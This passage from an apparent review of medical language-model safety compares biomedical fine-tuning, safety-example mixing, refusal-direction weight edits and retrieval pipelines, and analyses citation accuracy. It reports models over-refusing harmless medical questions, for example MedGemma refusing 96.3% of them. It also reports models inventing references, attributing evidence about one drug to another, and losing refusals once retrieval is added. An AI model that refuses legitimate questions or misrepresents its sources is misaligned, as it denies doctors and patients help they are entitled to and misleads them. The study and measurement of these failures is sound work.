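Medical fine-tuning could also improve safety by making ordinary answers more accurate. *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2025) found that it often made them less accurate. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are little guide to what today's best models can do. The study is still useful because it compares similar models with and without medical training.

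The researchers used clinical cases from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which they thought were unlikely to be in the medical models' fine-tuning data. The table shows five of the comparisons from their earlier preprint, *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024).

| General model and medical version | JAMA cases correct: general / medical | NEJM cases correct: general / medical |
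|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B | 65% / 66.4% | 74.6% / 74.1% |
| Llama 3 8B and OpenBioLLM-8B | 57.1% / 17.9% | 64.3% / 30% |
| Llama 2 70B and Med42-70B | 45.7% / 52.9% | 43.5% / 56.5% |
| Mistral 7B and BioMistral-7B | 52.1% / 27.9% | 46.4% / 37.2% |
| Mistral 7B and JSL-MedMNX-7B | 52.1% / 53.6% | 46.4% / 46.7% |

Two of the three small medical models did much worse than their general counterparts, while the third, Med42, did better. Prior exposure to the cases can't explain the lower scores. The general models may have seen some of the cases, which had been available online, but the medical models were built on those same general models.

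Some of the lowest scores probably reflect trouble following instructions more than a lack of medical knowledge. PMC-Llama-7B, another medical model, got 4.3% of the JAMA cases right, far below what guessing should achieve on multiple-choice questions. It was one of three medical models that produced no comprehensible answers until the researchers rearranged the prompt.

The result on hallucination is more worrying. One test measured whether a model could recognise that a long fictional patient record did not contain the information requested. Llama 3 70B scored 91.7% and OpenBioLLM-70B scored 62.9%, although the two had been almost equal on the journal cases. A doctor who asked OpenBioLLM for a potassium result that was missing from the notes would run a considerable risk of getting an invented one. Training on questions that always have answers could cause this, just as it could weaken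 refusals, but OpenBioLLM's developers do not report their training data, so outsiders cannot check. JSL-MedMNX was an exception to the pattern and did better on this test than the general Mistral model.

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* offers some evidence that medical fine-tuning can help. Reviewers compared an 8-billion-parameter medical model with GPT-4o at extracting information from clinical text. On factuality, they preferred the medical model's answers 35% of the time and GPT-4o's 24% of the time, and were neutral in 33% of cases. The developers were evaluating their own model, but fine-tuning plausibly helps with a narrow task that closely matches the training data.

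Dorfner and colleagues suggest retrieval as a better way to adapt models to medicine, though they did not test it.

### Mixing in safety examples

If fine-tuning on medical data weakens a model's refusals because the data contain no refusals, an obvious remedy is to add some. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which safety examples to add. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset rather than a medical one, and added examples from a pool of 2,483 safety examples.

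A language-model classifier sorted the pool into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the reply refused it. The researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time and found that refusals of harmful requests improved safety most. They then chose refusals evenly from different categories of harm, so that the model didn't learn to refuse only one kind of request. They call this behaviour-aware sampling. The table compares it with random sampling from the pool, using average harm scores on 700 harmful prompts, where 0 means no harm and 4 means severe harm.

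| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals from all categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The number of examples mattered more than how the researchers chose them. 150 carefully selected examples did about as well as one would expect from 200 random ones, and with 500 or more, careful selection made little difference. The abstract reports that adding 0.05% more training data reduced harm by up to 41%. That reduction matches a result with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, so the abstract seems to understate the amount tenfold.

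Selecting examples is still worthwhile, because adding more of them also made the model refuse more harmless questions. Pham and colleagues measured this with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Many medical questions are like this, including the mother's about paracetamol and her toddler. Beyond a few hundred examples, the model became little safer but kept refusing more harmless questions.

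The experiment doesn't show how much of a model's original safety this method preserves, because the researchers report no harm scores from before the fine-tuning. They found the same advantage for selected examples in four other models, but did not try medical training data.

### How far deliberate design helps

Nakao and Takemoto conclude from UltraMedical's results that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety if developers design it to. This is an interpretation, since they didn't investigate what UltraMedical's developers had done differently, but other experiments support it. Han and colleagues made medical models refuse more harmful requests without lowering their exam scores, and Pham and colleagues got large gains from a few hundred examples.

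Chhabra and colleagues even repaired finished medical models without any further training. They took the refusal direction *r* from the original chat model and used it to edit some of the medical model's weights. If *h* is the output of the edited part of a layer before the change, the new output is

h′ = h + β r, with β = α rᵀΠh

Here Π keeps only the part of *h* that is most active when the model processes harmful prompts, and rᵀ measures how much of that part lies along *r*. The researchers set the overall strength α separately for each model. β should be large for a harmful prompt, which pushes the model toward refusal, and close to zero for a harmless one.

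On harmful medical requests from MedSafetyBench, unsafe answers fell from 28.78% to 11.56% in the medical version of Llama 2, and from 20.0% to 5.44% in a Meditron3 model built on Gemma 2. Scores on two sets of medical questions did not change. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, but the researchers measured this with Alpaca instructions, which are much easier to tell from harmful requests than a worried parent's question about an overdose is.

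A simple reminder in the prompt is a poor alternative. When Nakao and Takemoto added one telling the model to be responsible, the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the smaller MedGemma model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

The evidence therefore supports deliberate design fairly well for refusals. But that design adds safety training, or an equivalent edit to the weights, so its success doesn't show that medical fine-tuning is safe by itself. The doctor treating the woman with raised potassium asks a legitimate question, so a stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests would not supply the missing warning about trimethoprim. It also would not stop a model from inventing a blood result. Developers could add training examples of checking for drug interactions or acknowledging that information is missing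 from a record, but none of these experiments tested that.

Developers need to use medical requests even when testing whether a model refuses. Before the repair, Chhabra and colleagues also gave the two medical models 100 general harmful requests, without trying to trick them. The Llama model complied with none and the Meditron3 model with one, so both would have passed a general safety test.

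## How retrieval supplies evidence, and when it hurts the answer

Retrieval changes only the prompt, so unlike medical fine-tuning, it cannot weaken the effects of safety training on the model's weights. But several programs in sequence select the text for the prompt, and any of them can leave out a sentence that would have protected the patient.

### From documents to a prompt

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pipeline that answers questions about oral cavity cancer using a single document, the 156-page German guideline on the disease. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that draws on 30 million abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical research. A larger corpus is more likely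 to contain the answer, but it also contains many more passages that resemble the question and don't help.

A program then splits the documents into passages. Vollmer and colleagues used passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) that followed the guideline's structure. Neighbouring passages overlapped by 64 tokens, so a sentence at a boundary would usually appear whole in one of them. Splitting can still separate a recommendation from its exception.

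For each question, the pipeline runs two searches. Keyword search, here with a standard formula called BM25, favours passages that contain the question's words, especially rare ones. It is good at finding the name of a drug, but a question about "high potassium" may miss a passage that only uses the word "hyperkalaemia". Embedding search is meant to cope with such differences. A smaller language model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and texts on similar subjects get lists that point in similar directions. The program compares them by cosine similarity:

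cos(q, d) = Σᵢ qᵢdᵢ / ( √(Σᵢ qᵢ²) × √(Σᵢ dᵢ²) )

Here *q* is the embedding of the question, *d* is the embedding of a passage, and the sums run over all the numbers in the lists. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The pipeline merges the two sets of results by rank. A passage in position *r* of a search gets 1/(60 + *r*) points. A passage that came third in one search and tenth in the other scores 1/63 + 1/70, or about 0.030. One that came first in one search but did not appear in the other scores only 1/61, or about 0.016. Another model, called a reranker, then reads the question together with each of the 20 best passages and reorders them. Reranking is more accurate than comparing embeddings but too slow for a whole corpus.

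Finally, the program puts the top five passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer. The model can still ignore the passages and answer from what it learned in training.

### When the warning stays in the corpus

The usual measure of a search is recall at *k*, the fraction of the needed passages in the corpus that appear among the first *k* results.

The woman described earlier has a bladder infection, takes an ACE inhibitor and has raised potassium. Her doctor asks what to prescribe for an uncomplicated bladder infection. In a simplified embedding with two numbers, the first measures how much a text concerns treating bladder infections, and the second measures how much it concerns potassium and drug interactions. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and none has such a clear meaning.) The doctor's question becomes (3, 1). If it also included her ACE inhibitor and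 blood result, it would become (3, 3).

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the short question (3, 1) | Similarity to the full question (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline: first-line antibiotics | (4, 1) | 0.997 | 0.857 |
| Guideline: length of treatment | (3, 0) | 0.949 | 0.707 |
| Drug label: contraindications | (2, 2) | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Drug label: warning about potassium | (1, 4) | 0.537 | 0.857 |

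If *k* is 3, the short question retrieves everything except the potassium warning, which ranks fourth. A safe answer needs both the list of antibiotics and the warning, so recall at 3 is 50%.

The full question brings the warning into the first three results and pushes out the passage on length of treatment, so recall at 3 rises to 100%. But a doctor who thought to add potassium to the question would have little need for the warning. It would be better for the system to add the patient's drugs and recent test results from the record every time.

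Recall gives every needed passage the same weight. Two systems with 92% recall may differ greatly in safety if one tends to miss follow-up details and the other warnings.

### One guideline, with and without retrieval

Vollmer and colleagues tested their pipeline by giving the same 50 questions to five models, each with and without retrieval. They compared each model with itself, so a difference between its two sets of answers can't come from one model being better than another. Retrieval recall at 5 was 92%.

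Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers. It was given the question, a reference answer taken from the guideline, and the reply, but not told which system had written the reply. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if the reply contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or invented specifics. A separate program checked whether citations pointed to a place in the retrieved passages.

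| Model | Accuracy: without / with retrieval | Answers with a hallucination: without / with | Citation score with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 / 4.34 | 36% / 4% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 / 4.38 | 64% / 4% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 / 4.34 | 58% / 6% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 / 4.44 | 26% / 2% | 65% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 / 4.48 | 28% / 4% | 89% |

Across the five models, hallucination fell from 42% of answers to 4%, and accuracy rose by 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The accuracy gains were large in the three weaker models. In DeepSeek and GPT-5 they were small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because models that already score above 4 out of 5 have little room to improve. This pattern may not be general, since on 25 further questions from the same guideline, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as the weaker models, and GPT-5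 gained 0.64. Hallucination fell more consistently. It fell in every model, on the further questions (from 32% to 1%), and on 20 questions about another German guideline, on jawbone damage from certain bone drugs (from 40% to 4%).

Conditions were close to ideal for retrieval. The questions and reference answers came from the document in the corpus, and 39 of the 50 questions asked for a fact or the strength of a recommendation, while only five described a patient. As Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge, a model given the right page should beat one relying on its training for the contents of a German guideline. The judge would also count a wrong recommendation grade as a hallucination, just as it would a wrong dose.

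Three surgeons also rated the answers. The researchers deleted all citations and references to the supplied text to hide which answers used retrieval. When asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Answers with retrieval averaged 264 words and the others 484, which may have helped the surgeons tell them apart, and experts may also recognise an answer that follows the guideline closely. A surgeon who expects retrieval to help may unintentionally rate such answers more generously. The surgeons' ratings showed nearly the same gain in accuracy as the judge's, 0.61 points, but they can't confirm it because the surgeons could tell which answers used retrieval.

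The automated judge only partly solves this problem. The researchers had checked its scores against those of the same surgeons, so its close agreement with them could mean that it shares their bias. A preference for long answers, which is a common worry about automated judges, doesn't explain the result, because the answers with retrieval were shorter. A gain of 0.48 points remained after adjustment for length.

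The absolute hallucination rates are less trustworthy than the fall in those rates. In an earlier round, the surgeons found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, while the judge later put the figure at 36%. In the same early round, a commercial system with access to the guideline had a higher rate (7.3%) than three of the four models without it. But when the surgeons and the judge rated the same answers in the later round, they flagged similar shares, 16.5% and 18.2% respectively. The surgeons seem to have become much stricter between rounds.

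The citation score rose from 0% to between 51% and 89% with retrieval, but the 0% was guaranteed, because the score counts only citations to retrieved passages and a model without retrieval has no passages to cite. In the earlier round, the four ordinary models named the guideline, a chapter or a level of evidence in 6% to 25% of their answers, and those citations would not count towards this score. The differences between models are more informative, because GPT-5 cited the passages far more reliably than Qwen3 did with the same pipeline. Even then, a citation to a real place in the guideline may not support the claim beside it.

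### What is lost between the search and the answer

With a broader corpus, the results can be far worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) asked 18 medical experts to examine each stage separately. The study used 100 real questions from patients and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval from a corpus that included PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Each question had a list of statements that a correct answer must contain. The experts made 80,502 judgments.

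The search program was designed for biomedical text, but only 22% of the 16 passages it returned for each question supported any of the required statements, even partly. For the exam questions, the figure was 15%. Together, the 16 passages covered just 33% of the required statements.

The models then chose badly among the retrieved passages. Of the passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited only 49% of the relevant passages it received. For Llama, the figures were 43% and 28%. The models' final answers were slightly worse than their answers without retrieval. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually correct fell by up to 6%, and Llama's coverage of the required statements fell by more than 5%.

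Llama's factual accuracy was also over 8% lower when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones. Irrelevant text may well mislead a model, but this comparison can't prove it, because the questions where the search fails may also be harder.

The findings about the search are more reliable than those about the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.76 on whether a passage was relevant, but only 0.51 on whether a statement was correct. A drop of 5 or 6% is small compared with that much disagreement, although the comparison is fairer because each expert rated all four answers to a question. The definition of relevance can also exclude useful passages. If the reference answer did not mention potassium, a passage with the potassium warning would count as irrelevant, even if the patient needed it.

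Kim and colleagues tried two fixes: filtering out irrelevant passages before the model sees them, and rewriting the question before the search, which is similar to using the full question in the potassium example. Together, the fixes raised Llama's scores by 12% and 8.2% on two difficult sets of exam questions, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%. These were multiple-choice scores, so they don't show whether the fixes would have improved the written answers that the experts criticised.

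Several differences could explain why retrieval helped so much in one experiment and not in the other. Vollmer and colleagues used a single guideline that contained the answers, two kinds of search, a reranker, five passages instead of 16, and mostly newer models. Nobody has tested these differences separately, but the corpus is a strong candidate. In the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed, gains were largest where the corpus was authoritative and closely matched to the question.

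### Three cases of harm

The same review mentions three studies in which retrieval made results worse. The largest, by Gaber and colleagues, used 2,000 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to judge how urgent each case was, name suitable specialists and suggest diagnoses, with and without the PubMed abstracts. The table gives the model's scores when it also had the patient's vital signs, such as blood pressure.

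| Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: exact level | 64.40% | 65.75% |
| Urgency: exact level or one level too urgent | 82.40% | 77.15% |
| Specialists: share of suggestions that matched | 78.86% | 77.28% |
| Specialists: at least one match | 88.55% | 86.45% |
| Diagnoses: share of suggestions that matched | 70.26% | 69.77% |
| Diagnoses: at least one match | 82.10% | 81.70% |
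| Average of the six | 77.76% | 76.35% |

Retrieval lowered the average by only 1.4 points and improved the exact judgment of urgency. Most of the harm is in the second row. Without retrieval, the model rated 18.0% of patients exactly one level too urgent, which is a fairly safe mistake. With retrieval, this fell to 11.4%, but few of those patients moved to the correct level. The share outside the accepted range rose from 17.6% to 22.9%. That group includes every patient the model rated less urgent than the hospital had, but also those it rated two or more levels too urgent, so the rise isn't purely in dangerous mistakes. Gaber and colleagues suggest that research papers are unlikely to teach a model to choose the more urgent level when in doubt. If so, retrieval made the model less cautious, which the small drop in the average barely reflects.

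The urgency results are also the most reliable part of the study because the correct levels came from hospital records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself chose the reference specialists and judged the diagnoses, although clinicians who checked samples mostly agreed with it.

In the second case, Noll and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval for emergency care in Germany. According to Patel and colleagues' summary, embedding search introduced formal errors into 23% of the answers, and physicians rated a Mixtral model without retrieval the most useful. "Formal errors" suggests faults in an answer's form, not necessarily in its medical content, so we can't treat 23% as the rate of dangerous advice. The study does show that retrieval can make a system less useful to doctors.

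In the third case, a small model, Llama-3-8B, lost 7.1% in accuracy on sleep-medicine cases when Li, Patel and colleagues (2026) added retrieval. They then split the documents by their table-of-contents headings and combined keyword search with an embedding model trained on biomedical text. These changes reversed the loss and produced an average gain of 6.1% in how often the first answer was correct. Some of the reviewers had worked on this study, though they took no part in assessing its risk of bias. The result fits the view that poor retrieval, rather than retrieval itself, lowers small models' accuracy.

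### Supplied evidence and retrieved evidence

Better search can help only if models use good evidence well. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety and accuracy follow different scaling laws in clinical large language models*, using 34 models and 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Before the models answered, a radiologist marked every option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. Choosing a marked wrong option counted as a high-risk error. The researchers called an error dangerously overconfident if it was clinically risky and the model gave nearly the same answer every time they repeated the question.

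| What the model received | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A short, correct explanation (clean evidence) | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a standard search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Passages from a search in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
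| As much text as the prompt would hold | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The clean evidence improved accuracy and reduced high-risk errors in all 34 models. But the radiologist wrote it, typically in about 32 words, to explain why the correct answer was correct. A search program doesn't know the correct answer beforehand, and Wind and colleagues treat the condition as an upper limit. Vollmer and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave DeepSeek the correct section of the cancer guideline directly. Its accuracy rose to 4.96 out of 5 and its hallucinations disappeared. Ordinary retrieval had already come fairly close in that study, with 4.44, but in radiology it produced only a small part of the improvement that clean evidence did.

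Multi-step search, in which the model gathers and combines evidence before it answers, produced more correct answers than standard search, but also slightly more high-risk errors and noticeably more overconfident ones. Compared with giving models the question alone, it reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 models and increased it in 18.

The distracting sentence was a mild test because the researchers did not allow it to reverse the diagnosis or make the right answer wrong. High-risk errors still rose by about a third, or roughly two more of the 200 questions for each model.

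Wind and colleagues conclude that the evidence a model receives matters more for safety than which model it is. The evidence condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family explained 8%. But two of the six conditions practically gave the model the answer, which must account for much of the 45%. The choice of model may matter more among systems a hospital could actually buy.

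The safety labels are also uncertain. A second, less experienced radiologist independently labelled all the options and agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. Every row uses the same labels, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The fall from 12.0% to 2.6% would probably remain if a different radiologist did the labelling, but the difference between 9.6% and 10.3% might not.

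### False passages and weaker refusals

A real corpus can contain more harmful material than a distracting sentence, such as a withdrawn guideline, a mistyped dose or a deliberately altered passage. The search offers little protection because cosine similarity measures whether a passage is on the subject of the question, not whether it is true. A falsified label that told doctors to ignore potassium would have nearly the same embedding as the genuine warning and would reach the model just as easily.

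A dangerous forgery and a surprising new recommendation can both contradict what the model learned in training, and the model may be unable to distinguish them from the prompt alone. Developers add retrieval partly so that new guidance can override old knowledge, so the model can't simply reject every passage that conflicts with its training. Training it to rely less on retrieved passages can make it less likely to repeat a forgery but more likely to reject a genuine new recommendation. Training can't establish which document is genuine, so the people who maintain the corpus have to protect it by controlling who can change it and removing expired guidance.

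Retrieved text can also weaken a model's refusals without changing its weights. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval can make a model less safe, even when the model is safe on its own and the documents are harmless. This may be partly because safety training often uses requests with no accompanying text, as in MedSafetyBench, so a harmful request that arrives with several pages of medical text looks unlike the examples the model learned to refuse. The instruction to answer from the passages also makes the model more likely to answer. A hospital that adds retrieval to a safety-trained model therefore needs to repeat the refusal tests with retrieval on.

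## What a citation shows and what it leaves unchecked

Retrieval gives a doctor a source to open, but how much that protects her patient depends on what she checks.

### Five questions about a citation

A citation is worthless if the source does not exist. If it does, the cited passage should state or imply the claim, concern the right drug or disease, and give advice that applies to the patient. Even then, the answer may leave out something important. The table assesses the reply about the woman with raised potassium on each of these points. In that reply, the model recommended three days of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and cited a guideline.

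| Question | Answer in the potassium case | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes | A library database |
| Does it support the claim? | Yes, where resistance is low | The cited passage |
| Is it about the right drug and disease? | Yes | The cited passage and the doctor's question |
| Does it apply to this patient? | Doubtful, because she takes an ACE inhibitor and her potassium is high | Her medical record |
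| Is anything important missing? | Yes, the potassium warning | Documents that the reply does not cite |

A checker with only the reply and the guideline would miss the last two problems. If the search never found the drug's label, even comparing the reply with every retrieved passage would not reveal the missing warning.

### Invented and retrieved references

A language model without retrieval writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting likely words. The reference may have a plausible title, an author who works in the field and a suitable journal, even though no such paper exists. A system with retrieval can instead copy the details from a document it has retrieved.

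Earlier studies, cited in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, estimated that language models had invented 30% to 69% of the references they wrote on biomedical subjects. A more recent audit in *BMJ Open* tested five popular chatbots in February 2025: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. Researchers asked each one 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group (2026) reports in *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* that half of the answers could plausibly have led a reader without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or harm. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions.

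The researchers also asked the chatbots for lists of ten scientific references. According to ScienceAlert, none produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, and the median score for completeness was 40%. The errors ranged from wrong authors and broken links to papers that did not exist. A reference to a real paper can lose points for a wrong author, so the score does not mean that 60% of the references were made up.

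The audit probably overstates how often ordinary users get bad answers, as the researchers acknowledge, because they wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation. The models it tested are also old by now, but newer ones still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is safer than inventing them but leaves the reader nothing to check.

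OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool that uses retrieval, did far better than the chatbots. In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. If the citations were independent, finding no fabrications would put the true fabrication rate below about 1 in 1,660 with 95% confidence. OpenEvidence and the chatbots were asked different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

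Retrieval therefore largely solves the problem of invented sources, at least in a well-built tool. But Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the sources supported the claims, and the tool they tested gave an average of 33 citations per prompt, far more than a doctor could read between patients.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

SourceCheckup is an automated method that splits a model's answer into statements and has a language model judge whether the cited sources support each one. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven models, 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but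 about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Doctors who assessed the results independently largely agreed with the automated judgments.

An unsupported statement can still be true. A model may correctly write that ACE inhibitors can raise potassium, but cite a page that only discusses blood pressure. The doctor could not confirm the statement by opening the page, but the statement would not mislead her. The 30% therefore measures how often checking fails, and the share of dangerous statements is presumably much lower.

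Unsupported statements also appear to cluster in the same answers, judging from the two figures for GPT-4o. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, a five-statement answer would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of the answers were fully supported. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

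GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer systems may cite more accurately. Automated checking also has limits. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) presents a program that checks each claim in an answer against retrieved medical literature. The paper recommends the program for screening and debugging, with human oversight where the stakes are high, because automatic verification can miss harmful claims and raise false alarms.

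### Evidence about the wrong drug

Suppose the woman's doctor asks how often trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole causes hyperkalaemia. The model's reply gives one or two extra cases per 1,000 infections and cites the British cohort study by Crellin and colleagues. The study exists and contains that figure, but its patients took trimethoprim alone. Other research reports higher relative risks for the combination, so the reply could make the drug seem safer than it is.

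In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) use the title phrase for this kind of error, in which a model presents real, cited evidence about one drug or disease as evidence about another. Such an answer can pass all the usual automatic checks, which look for invented claims and claims that do not match the retrieved text. For example, a document about drug Y might state that symptoms improved in 60% of patients. If the model copies that sentence into an answer about drug X, the sentence matches its source, but the surrounding text wrongly implies that the patients took X.

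Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that varied the conditions systematically. Under the hardest conditions, the models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases. The worst rate for a medical or biomedical model was 86.7%, so the 87% apparently comes from one of those. The researchers conclude that medical specialisation makes the failure worse. The maximum rate can't establish that, because a single bad model could produce it. The fairest test would compare each medical model with the general model it came from. The conclusion fits OpenBioLLM-70B's poor results when Dorfner and colleagues asked it for information that was missing from a patient's record, since in both tests a model must detect that it lacks the information it needs.

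The researchers then ran an ablation, removing the clinical evidence about specific drugs or diseases from the retrieved documents. The models stopped misattributing evidence, and every remaining failure was an invention. According to the paper, both errors have the same trigger, presumably a question that the documents cannot answer. The model borrows evidence about a similar drug if the documents contain it, and otherwise may make something up.

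If a hospital removed every passage about other drugs, the model might stop borrowing evidence from them but make claims with no source instead. With borrowed evidence, an alert reader could at least notice the wrong drug's name in the source. To avoid both errors, the model would have to say that it found no evidence about the drug in question. Developers might be able to train it to do this.

The 8% to 87% range comes from conditions designed to produce the error. Caruzzo and colleagues also measured a retrieval system already in use, on 740 pairs of a drug and a disease. It made the error for 7.8% of them, and for 13.6% of those that involved recently approved drugs. Allowing only for sampling error, the overall rate could be between about 6% and 10%. A hospital's rate would depend on which drugs its doctors ask about. New drugs have fewer publications, so a search is more likely to return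 evidence about older, related drugs. Doctors also need retrieval most for new drugs, because a model may have learned nothing about them in training.

### How well a checker catches the error

Caruzzo and colleagues also tested a check for whether the cited evidence is about the drug or disease in the question. Of the answers it flagged, 97.0% were deceptive (precision), and it flagged 98.7% of all the deceptive answers (recall).

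For the 740 pairs, a rate of 7.8% means about 58 deceptive answers. With a recall of 98.7%, the checker would catch 57 and miss one. With a precision of 97.0%, it would flag about 59 answers in total, including two false alarms. A hospital could easily have someone review 59 answers.

The calculation assumes that the precision applies to a collection in which 7.8% of answers are deceptive. Precision depends on how common the error is:

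precision = *r*π / ( *r*π + *f*(1 − π) )

Here π is the share of answers that are deceptive, *r* is the recall, and *f* is the share of sound answers that the checker wrongly flags. Before rounding, the calculation above gives about 1.8 false alarms among 682 sound answers, so *f* is about 0.26%. If the 97.0% instead came from a test in which half the answers were deceptive, *f* would be about 3%. The table shows what each value of *f* would mean in use.

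| | 740 answers, 58 deceptive, *f* = 0.26% | 740 answers, 58 deceptive, *f* = 3% | 740 answers, 7 deceptive, *f* = 0.26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 57 | 57 | 7 |
| Missed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| False alarms | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Precision | 97% | 73% | 79% |

The last column is for a hospital that has improved its search so that only 1% of answers are deceptive. The checker is as good as before, but a larger share of its warnings are now wrong, so doctors may start to ignore them.

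The precision and recall are also estimates. The researchers compared the checker with human judgments on a sample of answers and adjusted the results by inverse probability weighting, which counts an answer with a one in ten chance of selection as ten answers. A few heavily weighted labels can therefore change the result noticeably. Recall is especially sensitive when the expected number of misses is about one, since a second miss among 58 would lower it to about 97%.

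Checking that a cited source covers the right drug and disease would be worthwhile even if the real figures were somewhat worse, and Caruzzo and colleagues report that no existing evaluation framework does this. The check would not have helped the woman with the bladder infection, because the guideline cited in that reply did cover the right drug and disease.

### Evidence that does not fit the patient

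To apply a guideline, a model must compare its conditions with the facts of the case. *CARE-RAG* examined this step separately from the search, using guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a short psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Models still made errors on clinician-vetted questions when given authoritative passages. The paper therefore recommends testing a model's reasoning and consistency as well as its search. One therapy is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. But in Wind and colleagues' radiology test, the clean evidence that helped models so much explained the correct answer. A guideline rarely does that for a particular patient, because it is written for patients in general.

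Retrieval may even make answers depend more on irrelevant details. In *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG*, researchers changed the demographic details of patients in medical exam questions. The answers of three medical retrieval systems changed substantially more than those of two language models without retrieval. Changing these details can change which passages the search finds. Answers should sometimes change, because a patient's age or sex can affect which treatment is safe. But if a detail is irrelevant, two patients who need the same treatment could get different advice, each with citations that look sound.

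OpenEvidence shows that a tool can nearly eliminate invented references and still misapply evidence. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a test of the tool's advice on medicines by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues. The tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, and the study's findings included a dangerously high dose. Asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply. A doctor who checked only whether those papers existed would have missed this error.

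The researchers used specific medication questions, so their findings show that such errors happen but not how often. The rate matters because OpenEvidence claims that almost two-thirds of American physicians use the tool. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin group of health librarians, notes that earlier research on AI had largely overlooked inaccurate summaries of sources. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools alongside other resources. A doctor who looked up a dose elsewhere would catch an error, but through the other source and not the citation.

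### Accurate excerpts that mislead

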